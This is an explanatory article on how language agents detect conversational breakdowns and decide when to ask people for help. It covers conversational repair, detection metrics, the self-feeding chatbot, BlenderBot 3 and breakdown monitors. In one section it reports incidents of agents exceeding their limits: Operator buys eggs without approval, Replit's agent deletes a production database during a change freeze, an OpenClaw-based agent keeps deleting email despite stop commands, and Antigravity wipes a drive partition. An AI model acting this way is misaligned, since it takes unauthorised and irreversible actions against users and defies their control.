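# How language agents notice that a conversation is going wrong, and when they should ask a person for help

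## What the agent has to notice, and what it can ask for

Language agents are programs that talk with people and do work for them, such as searching records, writing code or buying a ticket. A large language model chooses each step, and the software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, instructions and a way to reach the user. An agent can misread a request, answer wrongly or act on a guess, and the user may not find out until later, if at all. A breakdown is a point where the agent's turn makes it hard for the user to continue the conversation. Self-monitoring is the agent's ongoing assessment, by any method, of whether the interaction is going well. A help request is any turn in which the agent asks a person for something it needs.

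Suppose a traveller with a ticket for Thursday writes to a booking agent on Wednesday, asking it to "move my flight to next Friday". Some English speakers would mean the Friday two days away, others the Friday of the following week. Both are sensible postponements, and the airline has seats on both days. The airline charges a fee for every change, so a wrong guess costs money to undo.

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of a message. A misunderstanding arises only when the listener settles on a meaning the speaker did not intend, and the difference is enough to change an action, a commitment or a conclusion. The traveller's sentence is ambiguous from the start, but it leads to a misunderstanding only if the agent picks the wrong Friday.

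### Detecting, deciding, asking

To handle the request well, the agent has to detect that the date is uncertain (or, later, that it chose badly), decide whether it needs a person to resolve the problem, and make a request that the traveller can recognise and answer. People often treat these three jobs as one, "knowing when to ask".

An agent that notices a missing fact doesn't always need to ask a person, because it may find the fact elsewhere. The traveller's calendar, for example, may show a conference that ends on one of the two Fridays. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a formal model of this choice in which one person looks after several tasks and is only intermittently available. The agent can learn a missing requirement by searching existing records or by asking the person. Searching takes time from other work, but the agent may keep searching while it waits for an answer,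 and it withdraws the question if it finds the requirement first.

Some gaps are not worth asking about even though only the person can fill them. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents Ask2Decide, which tests whether an agent can find the few missing facts that would change its decision. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a solver can compute whether a question was worth asking. In one task, two missing facts have the same form, but only one of them changes the best plan. In the booking case, the agent may not know whether the traveller prefers a window or an aisle seat, but the answer makes no difference if the flight has only one seat left.

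What counts as asking is not always obvious. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on vague business requests, counts an agent as asking only if it is waiting for the client to supply information that it cannot determine itself. Rhetorical questions and offers to continue, such as "Shall I also plot the routes?", do not count. By that standard, a booking agent that writes "Your flight is now this Friday, shall I change the hotel too?" has not asked about the date.

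Keeping the jobs apart matters because their failures look alike from outside. An agent that rebooks without asking may have missed the second reading, noticed it and guessed, or had no way to reach the traveller. A better detector helps only in the first case.

### What brings an error to light

Which errors an agent can catch depends on the evidence that exposes them. The easiest to catch is a misunderstanding that the user explicitly corrects, as when the agent confirms a flight for the day after tomorrow and the traveller replies "no, the week after". But this evidence comes late, and only if the confirmation is specific enough to reveal the mistake. If the agent had written "Done, you now fly on Friday", it and the traveller could have gone on with different Fridays in mind.

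Many wrong answers draw no objection. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found some failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those the failure was invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem; in 12% it was visible, and the remaining 9% were mixed. This is partly because the user wrote only once in 63% of all the conversations, and so had no later turn in which to complain. The longer conversations give more secure evidence, because those users could object, and 50% of the failures there were still invisible. Potts and Sudhof also put 2,000 of the single-message requests to newer models. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, and most remaining failures were still invisible, but that is close to guaranteed when no user is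 there to react.

An agent can notice missing information before it acts by comparing the request with what the task requires. A rebooking needs one date, for example, and the traveller's sentence allows two. The agent can notice a contradiction by comparing two pieces of information it already has. Suppose the traveller also asks to keep the hotel booking unchanged, and that booking ends the night before the flight on one possible date but a week before the flight on the other. The agent can see that the later date fits badly without waiting for a complaint. Contradictions can also occur within an agent's own answers, and Potts and Sudhof found that these tend to occur together with confident wrong answers.

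An agent can also take an action the user did not authorise, even when its facts are right and the action works as planned. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly documented incidents and found such a violation in 261 of them. The study covers only incidents that reached public repositories, so it does not show how often these violations happen in ordinary use. In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. In another, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. To catch such errors, an agent has to check its actions against what the user has permitted, because checking its facts will not reveal them.

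Delay makes any of these harder to trace. Abbaschian borrows two terms from Suchman's 1987 work on people and machines. A false alarm occurs when a system identifies trouble that does not exist, and a garden path occurs when an error stays hidden until its source is hard to reconstruct. An incident collected by Wang and colleagues fits the second term well. An agent from the app-building service Lovable wrote an access check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and the fault shipped unnoticed in more than 170 apps.

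### Four kinds of help request

What the agent should ask for depends on what it lacks.

| Help request | What the agent lacks | In the booking case |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification question | Missing or ambiguous information about what the user wants | "Do you mean this Friday or Friday of next week?" |
| Feedback request | Knowledge of what went wrong, after a suspected error | "You seem unhappy with the change. Is it the date or the time?" |
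| Approval request | Permission for a particular action | "The airline charges $60 for this change. Shall I go ahead?" |
| Handoff | The ability or the authority to continue | The agent passes the conversation to airline staff, who can waive the fee |

These do not substitute for one another. A traveller who tells the agent the date has not given it permission to spend $60. Operator could have asked the journalist good questions about eggs and still bought them without approval. A handoff succeeds only when a person gains control. Wang and colleagues therefore count failed transfers together with failed attempts to stop an agent, such as when an agent built on the OpenClaw software kept deleting a user's email despite repeated commands to stop.

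### How people repair a conversation

People face the same problems when they talk to each other, and the way they deal with them is well studied. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) is the classic account, based on recordings of natural talk. The term is "repair" rather than "correction" because much of it involves no mistake, as when a speaker searches for a forgotten name. Every repair has a trouble source, the stretch of talk that causes the difficulty. Someone initiates the repair, and it then succeeds or fails. The person who initiates it need not be the one who carries it out.

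One of their examples resembles the booking request. A speaker asks whether school ends next week, and another says yes, then corrects himself, unprompted, to the week after. Speakers get the first chances to fix what they said, within the same turn or in the brief gap after it, and another chance after the listener replies. Listeners mostly wait until the turn ends, often a moment longer, and then tend to point out the problem and let the speaker fix it. When one man in the recordings calls a woman a "waiter", his listener repeats the word as a question, and the first man supplies "waitress". Listeners who do offer a correction often soften it into a guess, such as "you mean X?".

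This is the preference for self-correction. Schegloff and colleagues use "preference" in a technical sense, to refer to how turns and opportunities are arranged rather than what the participants would like.

Listeners in informal conversation start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) report this rate in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, based on 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours of conversation in twelve languages from eight language families. Repair as a whole is more frequent, since the count excludes repairs that speakers start themselves. In every language listeners relied on the same three forms. In the booking example these would be, from least to most specific, "Sorry?", "Which Friday?" and "This Friday, the day after tomorrow?" People choose the most specific form they can, so the listener says more and the speaker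 can say less. On average, the signal and solution together were about as long as the single turn they repaired.

This is encouraging for an agent that is listening, since people already expect short, specific questions from each other. When the agent is speaking, though, it may not get the usual requests for clarification. Abbaschian reports an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016) in which people initiated repair less often in a text interface, and even less often when they knew that an artificial agent had produced the words. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* finds many repairs in online text between people that someone starts but nobody completes. An agent that relies on its user to flag trouble as often as people do face to face will therefore miss much of it.

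The analogy is weaker still for actions. A speaker can easily replace a word, but an agent that has rebooked a flight can't undo the booking by rephrasing. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which Google's Antigravity agent, while trying to clear a project's cache, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the data largely failed. An agent's equivalent of same-turn self-correction therefore has to happen before it acts.

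### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Anyone who builds a detector needs a way to measure how well it works, and an early study of voice assistants provides real counts. In *Look at Me When I Talk to You*, Cuadra, Lee and colleagues (2021) filmed 21 people using Amazon's Alexa. In one exchange, Alexa was asked to spell "seven" and spelled "salmon" instead. The researchers then showed silent clips of the users' faces to 125 online workers, who made 2,875 judgements about whether the person in the clip had got what they wanted.

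| | Worker judged: error | Worker judged: no error |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa had made an error | 667 | 583 |
| Alexa had answered correctly | 782 | 843 |

The base rate is the share of cases with a real error, here 1,250 of 2,875, or 43%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. The workers raised 1,449 alarms, and 667 of them, or 46%, were right. Recall is the share of real errors that the detector catches, here 667 of 1,250, or 53%. F1, here 49%, combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, and stays close to the lower of the two when they are far apart.

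These figures mean little without the base rate. The workers' precision was 46%, but raising alarms at random would have given 43%. Calling every clip an error would have given perfect recall and an F1 of 61%, higher than the workers' actual score. Precision also falls when errors are rarer. Suppose the same workers watched 1,000 clips, 50 of which showed an error. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, they would catch about 27 errors and raise about 457 false alarms, so about one alarm in eighteen would be real.

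The same measures apply to questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on how they ask about blockers, which are gaps or contradictions that only a person can resolve. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that bear on a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. If an agent asks fifty questions, and only four are relevant but those four resolve all four of the task's blockers, its recall is 100%, its precision 8% and its F1 about 15%. Asking indiscriminately scores badly here because useful questions are scarce, whereas errors were so common in the Alexa clips that raising alarms indiscriminately scored well.

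Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence that its answers or actions are right and how often they are right. If a booking agent states 80% confidence on fifty bookings, about forty should turn out right; if only thirty do, the agent is overconfident. Good calibration alone is not enough for an agent to know when to ask. An agent that assigns 80% confidence to every booking and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot use that figure to work out which travellers it should have asked.

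## A chatbot that asks what it should have said: one full cycle

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early chatbot that detected when a conversation was going wrong, asked the user what it should have said, and learned from the answer. The paper calls it the self-feeding chatbot because it drew new training examples from its own conversations. It only made small talk, so a mistake would at most briefly confuse the user. Later systems that learn from their users kept only some of its parts.

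### From a reply to a training example

The chatbot chose its replies from a stock of 127,712 written by people. At each turn, a small neural network scored all of them based only on the bot's last message and the user's answer to it, and the bot sent the one with the highest score. The network had learned from PersonaChat, a collection of short conversations between paid strangers getting to know each other. A second network estimated from the recent conversation whether the user was satisfied.

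Each turn then went like this:

1. The user replies to the bot's last message.
2. The second network gives a satisfaction score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score is above 0.5, the bot stores the user's reply as an example of what a person would say at that point, and carries on.
4. If it is below 0.5, the bot asks "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" It stores the answer together with the conversation as it stood before the bad reply.
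5. After an answer, the bot thanks the user, asks for a new topic and clears its memory of the conversation.

From time to time the researchers retrained the bot on everything it had stored.

In one conversation, the user asked the bot what its last mistake was, and the bot replied that it had a toothpick business. The user wrote "that's not what i asked." The bot asked what it could have said, and the user answered "told me about a recent mistake."

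The bot's question in that exchange was longer than the standard one. It included the words "whether i messed up or not", which a user with no complaint can still answer. It also quoted the message that the bot had failed to answer, which makes clear which message the bot means. Hancock and colleagues left comparing different questions to later work.

This feedback request doesn't repair the conversation. The bot points to the trouble source, collects the solution and then changes the subject. The person who answers doesn't benefit, because the answer only helps the next version of the bot. The bot also asked often, collecting 40,000 answers over 17,250 conversations of ten turns each, or more than two per conversation.

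### Noticing that the user is unhappy

To get data for the detector, the researchers paid people to chat with the bot and rate each of its messages from 1 to 5. They counted a rating of 1 as dissatisfied and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 as satisfied, and discarded the 2s. They then compared three ways of finding the dissatisfied turns.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: low confidence in the top reply | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
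| Uncertainty: small gap between the top two replies | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Either uncertainty method, if at least half the alarms must be right | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Hand-written patterns | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Classifier trained on 1,000 rated turns | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Classifier trained on 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Classifier trained on 40,000 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The uncertainty methods amount to flagging every turn. If 38% of the test turns were bad, a detector that flagged every turn would have a precision of 0.38, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.55, the same figures as the gap method. The 38% is an inference, but the stricter setting supports it. When at least half the alarms had to be right, the methods found only 4% of the bad turns. The researchers set each threshold to give the highest F1, and when a score carries almost no information, that threshold flags every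 turn, as with the Alexa clips.

The six hand-written patterns match complaints such as "what do you mean?" or "that doesn't make sense". They miss most of the trouble and have the lowest F1 of the main methods. But nine out of ten of their flags are correct, so users would find them far less annoying than the uncertainty methods.

The classifier is clearly better than both, and 1,000 rated turns were enough to get most of the benefit. More data improved its precision but not its recall. Suppose again that 380 of 1,000 turns are bad. The classifiers trained on the least and the most data each catch about 319 of them, but the first raises about 61 false alarms and the second about 13. Both precisions would be lower for a bot that failed less often. Both classifiers also miss about 61 bad turns, even though one had forty times as much data as the other. Some of these may be cases where the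 user gave the lowest rating and then wrote something neutral.

In other cases, the classifier simply missed the user's complaint. In one conversation that used the smallest classifier, a user told the bot "that has nothing to do with what i said," and the bot carried on with a remark about straightening its hair. Under its own rule, the bot would also have stored the complaint as a reply to imitate.

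### How much the user's reaction gives away

The comparison is uneven because the classifier uses the user's reaction, while the uncertainty methods assess the bot's message before the user has reacted. Hancock and colleagues chose to use the reaction deliberately, arguing that it is easier to recognise a mistake that has already happened than to avoid making it. Waiting for a reaction is reasonable in small talk, but a booking agent that waits will already have paid the airline's fee by the time the traveller reacts.

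Uncertainty is also hard to use in small talk. If someone mentions seafood, the bot can say that it loves seafood or that fish is disgusting, and uncertainty about which to say does not mean that either reply is wrong. The failure of these two methods is therefore weak evidence about the confidence measures available for current models.

Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) ran a fairer test in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*. They trained the same kind of classifier with and without the user's next message. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of good and bad replies labeled correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The classifier reached 96% with the next message and 75% without it. Seeing the user's reaction therefore added about 21 points, but a trained classifier could also learn a good deal from the conversation and the bot's reply alone.

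Even the 96% depends on unusually helpful users. The conversations came from a dataset called FITS. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) paid people to chat with several bots and explain what was wrong with every unsatisfactory reply, which makes the errors easy to find. Shi and colleagues also tried their classifiers on 923 replies from a public chatbot, whose users did not have to explain anything. Balanced accuracy fell to 60% with the user's next message and 57% without it. The corresponding F1 scores were higher, at 0.71 and 0.65, but a balanced accuracy of 60% is not far above guessing. Some of the drop may come from the change of chatbot, since the classifiers had no training on the new conversations.

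The self-feeding chatbot's figures probably benefited in the same way. The workers had to enter a rating with every reply they wrote, so they were already thinking about the quality of the bot's last message. Throwing out the 2s removed many of the mildly unhappy users, who are the hardest to recognise and whom a live detector can't exclude.

Modern chatbots make fewer blatant errors, and their users may react less plainly. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) uses self-reported labels from users to test whether a user's next message in a text chat reveals dissatisfaction, and concludes that it does "to some extent". Useful cues seem to include changes in how the user behaves and writes.

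### What the answers taught the bot

The bot always asked the same question but got several kinds of answer. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% were replies the bot could have sent word for word, such as "my favorite food is pizza". Another 24.5% contained a usable reply inside a suggestion ("you could say hey, i'm 30. how old are you?"). Instructions made up 14.5% ("answer the question about having children!"), and the remaining 8% offered several options.

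The bot used these answers, uncleaned and unsorted, to learn a second task, predicting what feedback a user would give at a certain point in a conversation. This task shared a network with the main task of choosing a reply, and a marker in front of each feedback example kept the two apart. The bot could therefore learn from "answer the question about having children!" without starting to say it to people.

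The researchers tested each version by giving it a conversation and 20 candidate replies, 19 of them picked at random. The score is how often it chose the person's actual reply, so random guessing would score 5%.

| Training data | With 20,000 human examples | With 131,000 human examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations between people only | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| Plus 60,000 replies from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
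| Plus 60,000 answers to the bot's question | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Plus both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

On average, an answer improved the bot more than a reply from a satisfied user did, probably because each answer addresses something the bot got wrong. With the smaller starting set, 20,000 answers raised the score to 35.0%, almost as much as 60,000 satisfied replies did. Fresh answers helped slightly more. When the researchers retrained the bot halfway through collecting 40,000 answers, the final score was 37.1% instead of 36.7%. Retraining midway made no such difference with satisfied replies.

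The gains shrink from 9.4 points to 1.6 as the starting data grows. A bot trained on 60,000 examples from conversations between people scored 39.1%, so the 120,000 examples from deployment helped about as much as 40,000 more examples from conversations between people. Their main advantage is that the bot can collect them without anyone writing new training conversations.

The test is also much easier than the bot's actual job. With 10,000 candidates to choose from, the complete cycle raised the score from 0.8% to 2.0% for the smaller starting set, and from 2.5% to 2.8% for the larger. Many of the 10,000 would have been acceptable replies, so these scores understate how often the bot chose a sensible one. Picking out a person's exact reply is also only an indirect measure of whether people would rather talk to the retrained bot.

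Adding the bot's own messages that seemed to satisfy users to its training data lowered its score from 30.3% to 22.7%. The researchers also tried to pick out only the very good messages, but even with over 34,000 training examples, their detector's precision never exceeded 0.70 when it caught at least a tenth of them. Good replies are harder to detect than complaints because complaints resemble each other, while a good reply looks like normal conversation, which the bot was still being trained to recognise.

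### Asking for more than a comment

The FITS project compared the self-feeding chatbot's learning method with more demanding kinds of feedback. Its bots could search the internet. After a bad reply, the worker marked whether the problem was the search query, the use of the results or something else. Depending on the cause, the worker then supplied a better query, picked out the relevant passage or wrote a better reply.

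In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report that people judged 33.2% of the replies from BlenderBot 2, one of the starting models, to be good. Training on free-text comments using Hancock's method raised this to 37.0%. Training on the better replies gave 40.3%, and training on corrections to the faulty step gave 42.0%. The bot improved more with more exact feedback, but the paid workers had to do a lot more than type a sentence to provide it.

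Shi and colleagues got a worse result from free-text comments. When they trained BlenderBot 2 to produce the comments, the overlap between its replies and good human-written ones fell from 14.7 to 12.6 on one test set. They used only a fifth of the data and measured the outcome differently. What people were asked may also matter. FITS workers explained what was wrong, while the self-feeding chatbot asked what it should have said. A comment like "You are talking nonsense!" shows that the bot failed but doesn't include a better reply.

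The researchers trained a separate model to rewrite bad replies using the comments. They kept the roughly 62% of cases where the comment seemed specific enough, then trained the chatbot on those rewritten replies. The share of good replies rose from 33.2% to 41.9%.

### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a website open to adults in the United States. It relied on users, rather than a detector, to flag bad messages. A user who disliked a message could click a thumbs-down and choose a reason from a menu. The bot then apologised in its next turn and sometimes asked what it could have done better. This avoided interrupting people who were content, but problems went unnoticed unless users reported them.

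Users seldom rated the bot's messages. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 2.76 million of these messages and found that users had rated fewer than 5% of them, with thumbs up and thumbs down about equally common. The researchers also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample, and they judged about 17% of the messages to be bad. Combining the counts suggests that crowdworkers would agree with roughly 51% of the thumbs-down ratings (precision), and that users gave a thumbs-down to only about 6% of the messages crowdworkers would call bad (recall). Not every disagreement is the user's mistake, since users sometimes know better than a stranger whether a reply was useful to them.

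The public was also less well behaved than paid workers. About 30% tried to provoke the bot or sent it toxic messages, and the crowdworkers approved of only 66% of what the humans wrote, against 83% of what the bot wrote. This reversed two of the 2019 results in experiments with a small version of the bot. Imitating all the users' messages lowered its quality score from 83.3% to 79.0%. Learning from all the bot's own messages, which had done damage in 2019, raised the score very slightly, to 84.2%. In 2019, the self-feeding chatbot had imitated only users who seemed satisfied, and its own messages were much poorer.

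Training directly on the thumbs ratings gave 85.1%. Training a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would call a message good, and using it to label every message the bot had sent worked much better. The bot then learned to make the good messages more likely and the bad ones less likely, and scored 90.4%. That score is inflated because the same reward model was used to calculate it. Xu and colleagues used human evaluators for the full-sized successor, BlenderBot 3x. They judged 94.4% of its responses good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

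The satisfaction classifier was back in use, but now it sorted old conversations for training. It no longer decided when to ask, so its mistakes did not interrupt anyone.

Hostile users need separate treatment because they can give false feedback on purpose. Shuster and colleagues report a benchmark in which half the users are trolls. Ordinary training led to an error rate of 31%. The best filter, which used each user's whole record as well as the individual message, reduced it to 12%.

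### Corrections that nobody asked for

Recent systems mostly learn from what users write without being asked for feedback. People who get a poor answer often report the error, repeat an instruction or ask for another version, and each of these replies is evidence about the quality of the answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses such feedback, together with users' long-term histories, to train models by reinforcement learning. It reports clear gains from training on a fixed set of conversations, but only proposes a deployed model that keeps learning from its current users.

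Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to do this without a satisfaction score or a reward model. Their method depends on the fact that a language model can usually improve its answer once it has seen the user's objection. They take the original answer and have the model compute the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) twice, once normally and once with the user's next message in view. The training signal for each token is the difference:

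log P(token | conversation, next message) − log P(token | conversation)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. The words after "YES" are less probable with the objection in the context than without it. This drop gives them a negative signal, so training makes the model less likely to add them next time. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities with and without the user's reply are nearly equal, and the model learns almost nothing. The self-feeding chatbot needed a threshold to separate useful replies from useless ones, but this method relies mostly on the size of the signal.

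The researchers trained four small open models on 14,000 real conversations that showed signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. Most of the improvements were modest. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B improved less on the first two tests and lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts.

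The method also adapted a model to one user's taste. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. Another language model simulated this user and judged the answers, so real people may be harder to learn from.

A model can learn from a correction only if the user writes one. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the curated collection ended after a single answer and were no use for training. Such conversations were even more common in Potts and Sudhof's ChatGPT data. Asking for feedback might get a reply from some of the users who would otherwise leave without commenting.

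Unsolicited corrections carry the same risk as BlenderBot 3's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method alone cannot distinguish a user correcting the model from one gradually steering it towards unsafe behaviour.

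## Detecting trouble from the conversation itself

An unsolicited correction can help improve the next version of the model, and it can also help the person who wrote it if the agent notices it in time. A monitor is a program that reads a conversation as it unfolds and judges whether something has gone wrong. It can be part of the agent or a separate model, and it can look at the user's reactions, what the agent has just said, or both.

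### What users do when an answer is wrong

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, counted how often users react to an answer without being asked. They read 223 English conversations with various chat models, all long enough for the user to reply at least once, and found 101 reactions in 77 of them.

| What the user does | In the booking case | Cases |
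|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Please move my flight to Friday of next week" | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Is that the day after tomorrow?" | 24 |
| Points out the error and corrects it | "No, I meant the week after" | 18 |
| Points out the error only | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Confirms or thanks | "Great, thank you" | 9 |

All of these except thanks are signs of trouble, though a request for clarification is a mild one, since the answer may have been right but incomplete. Rephrasing is the most common sign. It has no fixed wording, so a monitor can detect it only by comparing the message with what the user asked before.

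Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used the language model Mixtral-8x7B to search the same conversations for these reactions. It returned 134 passages, 58 of which matched the human annotation, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. Some of the mismatches are debatable. One user asked a model how it worked and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the annotator labeled it a new question.

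Users may have become more forthcoming. In 100 conversations with the self-feeding chatbot of 2019, annotators found 48 errors but only 11 reactions of the four negative kinds. The newer conversations contain about 41 such reactions per 100. The comparison is loose, because people making small talk have less reason to insist on a right answer than people who want a task done.

Even so, most failures in the ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof analysed drew no overt complaint. The failures that did draw one were most over-represented in software development, where users can often see that the code doesn't work.

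Offering users a rating button yields little feedback. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied 15,000 users of the coding agent OpenHands. Users were invited to give a rating out of five stars each time the agent finished a piece of work, but they rated only about 5% of interactions.

A user's departure is the hardest cue to interpret. A user who closes a chat window may have given up or may have got what they came for. On the phone, a hang-up is more informative if it comes late in the call but before the caller's business is finished.

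A monitor can also extract such cues first and then judge the conversation from them. Potts and Sudhof had language models tag each turn with any of 63 signals, such as the user expressing frustration or the agent acknowledging a correction. In a second pass, models judged from the tags alone whether the conversation had failed. Two models had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 when judging from the tags and 0.62 when judging from the raw conversations, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the improvement is unsurprising, because both models were reading the same short list of tags. Two models can also agree and both be wrong.

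### Labelling breakdowns turn by turn

The cues so far come from the user's next message, which the 2019 satisfaction classifier also relied on. The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, a series of public competitions, sets a harder task. A program reads the conversation through the system's latest turn and must judge whether that turn is a breakdown, without seeing the user's reply. In one example, a chatbot says it is nice to go shopping alone, then two turns later says it is fun to go shopping with somebody.

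Between 15 and 30 annotators label each turn as a breakdown, a possible breakdown or no breakdown. They often disagree, which is reasonable, since one person may see the shopping remarks as a contradiction and another as a change of mood. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (Ghassel, Li and Zhu, 2025) follows the common practice of labelling a turn a breakdown if at least half of the annotators chose "breakdown" or "possible breakdown".

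This simplification hides disagreement and doubt among the annotators. Suppose that, of 30 annotators, 10 choose "breakdown", 6 "possible breakdown" and 14 "no breakdown". The turn counts as a breakdown, with 16 votes out of 30, although only a third of the annotators were sure there was one. If two of those who chose "possible breakdown" had chosen "no breakdown", the label would have flipped. A program that labels such a turn differently is marked wrong for disagreeing with a narrow majority, so nobody should expect an accuracy near 100%.

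### A small monitor with a larger model behind it

Ghassel and colleagues built a monitor that checks each reply before the user sees it. It returns a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. The user gets the reply if the label is "no breakdown", or if the label is "breakdown" but the confidence is below a set threshold. Otherwise a larger model writes a new reply and the monitor checks that too, up to a fixed number of times.

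The monitor is a version of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model whose 8 billion parameters make it small enough to run on every turn. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote reasoning for each labelled turn in the challenge's English and Japanese data, and the small model learned to produce both the label and the reasoning. The researchers scored the labels and the confidence but not the reasoning. When they prompted models, they found that those that gave their reason first made more considered decisions, while those that gave the label first tended to justify it with too much confidence.

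They also tested the monitor on BETOLD, a collection of 13,524 service calls between customers and an agent. About a third of the calls count as breakdowns, meaning that late in the call the customer hung up or had to be forwarded to a person. To protect privacy, the data contain codes for what each speaker was doing, such as "provide device details", instead of the words.

| Accuracy | English chats | Japanese chats | BETOLD calls |
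|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the more common label every time | about 66% | about 54% | about 67% |
| Llama-3.1 8B before training | 73.2% | 65.0% | 60.2% |
| The trained monitor | 81.5% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Best earlier specialised classifier | 77.9% | 76.7% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without examples | 82.7% | 81.3% | 75.1% |

The top row is inferred from the share of breakdowns in BETOLD and, for the chats, from the models' accuracy and F1 scores. On English chats, the monitor almost matches a much larger model of its time. On Japanese chats, it does worse than the earlier classifier, which Ghassel and colleagues attribute to too little Japanese training data.

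Training raised accuracy by 7 percentage points on BETOLD, whose calls were unlike anything in the training data, but this is weak evidence that detection improved. A program that always answered "no breakdown" would have been about as accurate as the trained model, and the F1 score for breakdowns did not rise (59.9% before training, 59.7% after). If a third of the test calls were breakdowns, these figures mean that training reduced false alarms but lowered recall from about 90% to about 74%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed breakdown does.

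Ghassel and colleagues use the annotators' disagreement to test the monitor's confidence. For each turn i they take the share of annotators who saw a breakdown, pᵢ, and the monitor's confidence, cᵢ, and average the squared difference over all N turns:

error = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − pᵢ)²

If 60% of the annotators see a breakdown and the monitor's confidence is 0.9, that turn contributes 0.09 to the error, the square of the 0.3 gap. The monitor's error on English chats is 4.9, evidently on a scale multiplied by 100, against 9.1 for the same model before training. An error of 4.9 corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points between the monitor's confidence and the annotators' share, and the Japanese figure of 8.8 to about 30. Calibration usually means comparing confidence with how often the monitor is right, whereas this measure compares it with the share of annotators who see a breakdown.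 That suits a task on which people disagree, since a good monitor's confidence should be closer to 0.5 on turns that divide the annotators.

The paper's estimate that the arrangement saves 54% of the cost was calculated rather than measured in a trial. It assumes a 15-turn conversation in which a 70-billion-parameter model normally answers and a 405-billion-parameter model takes over in 10% of turns. With the monitor, this costs 2.1 cents, compared with 4.6 cents for the larger model alone. The smaller model alone would cost 1.4 cents, so an operator content with that model would pay about 54% more for the arrangement. The calculation leaves out the cost of the drafts that the larger model replaces.

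"Escalate" here means passing the reply to a bigger model, not to a person. That may be enough when a reply is incoherent or irrelevant, because a better model can often improve it from the same conversation. It does not help with the traveller's ambiguous "next Friday", because the conversation doesn't show which of the two dates the traveller meant.

*Team Irisapu Project Description for DRC2023* (Ohashi, Agatsuma and colleagues, 2023) describes a travel-agent robot that asked the user for help when a conversation broke down. GPT-3 checked every turn for a breakdown, and if it found one, the robot apologised, asked whether it had said something wrong and invited the user to repeat themselves. Users rated the robot poorly in a competition, but a bug had delayed its replies by more than a minute, so the ratings are little evidence of whether asking the user helped.

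### Hearing and seeing trouble

In principle, speech and video give a monitor more information than text does, but the workers who watched silent clips of Alexa's users did little better than chance at spotting wrong answers. Cuadra and colleagues also asked a second group of workers whether the person in a clip was waiting for a reply or just sitting there. Telling the two apart matters when the assistant fails to hear a request, because it then has no record that anything went wrong. The second group was right in 54% of 456 judgements, compared with 50% for guessing.

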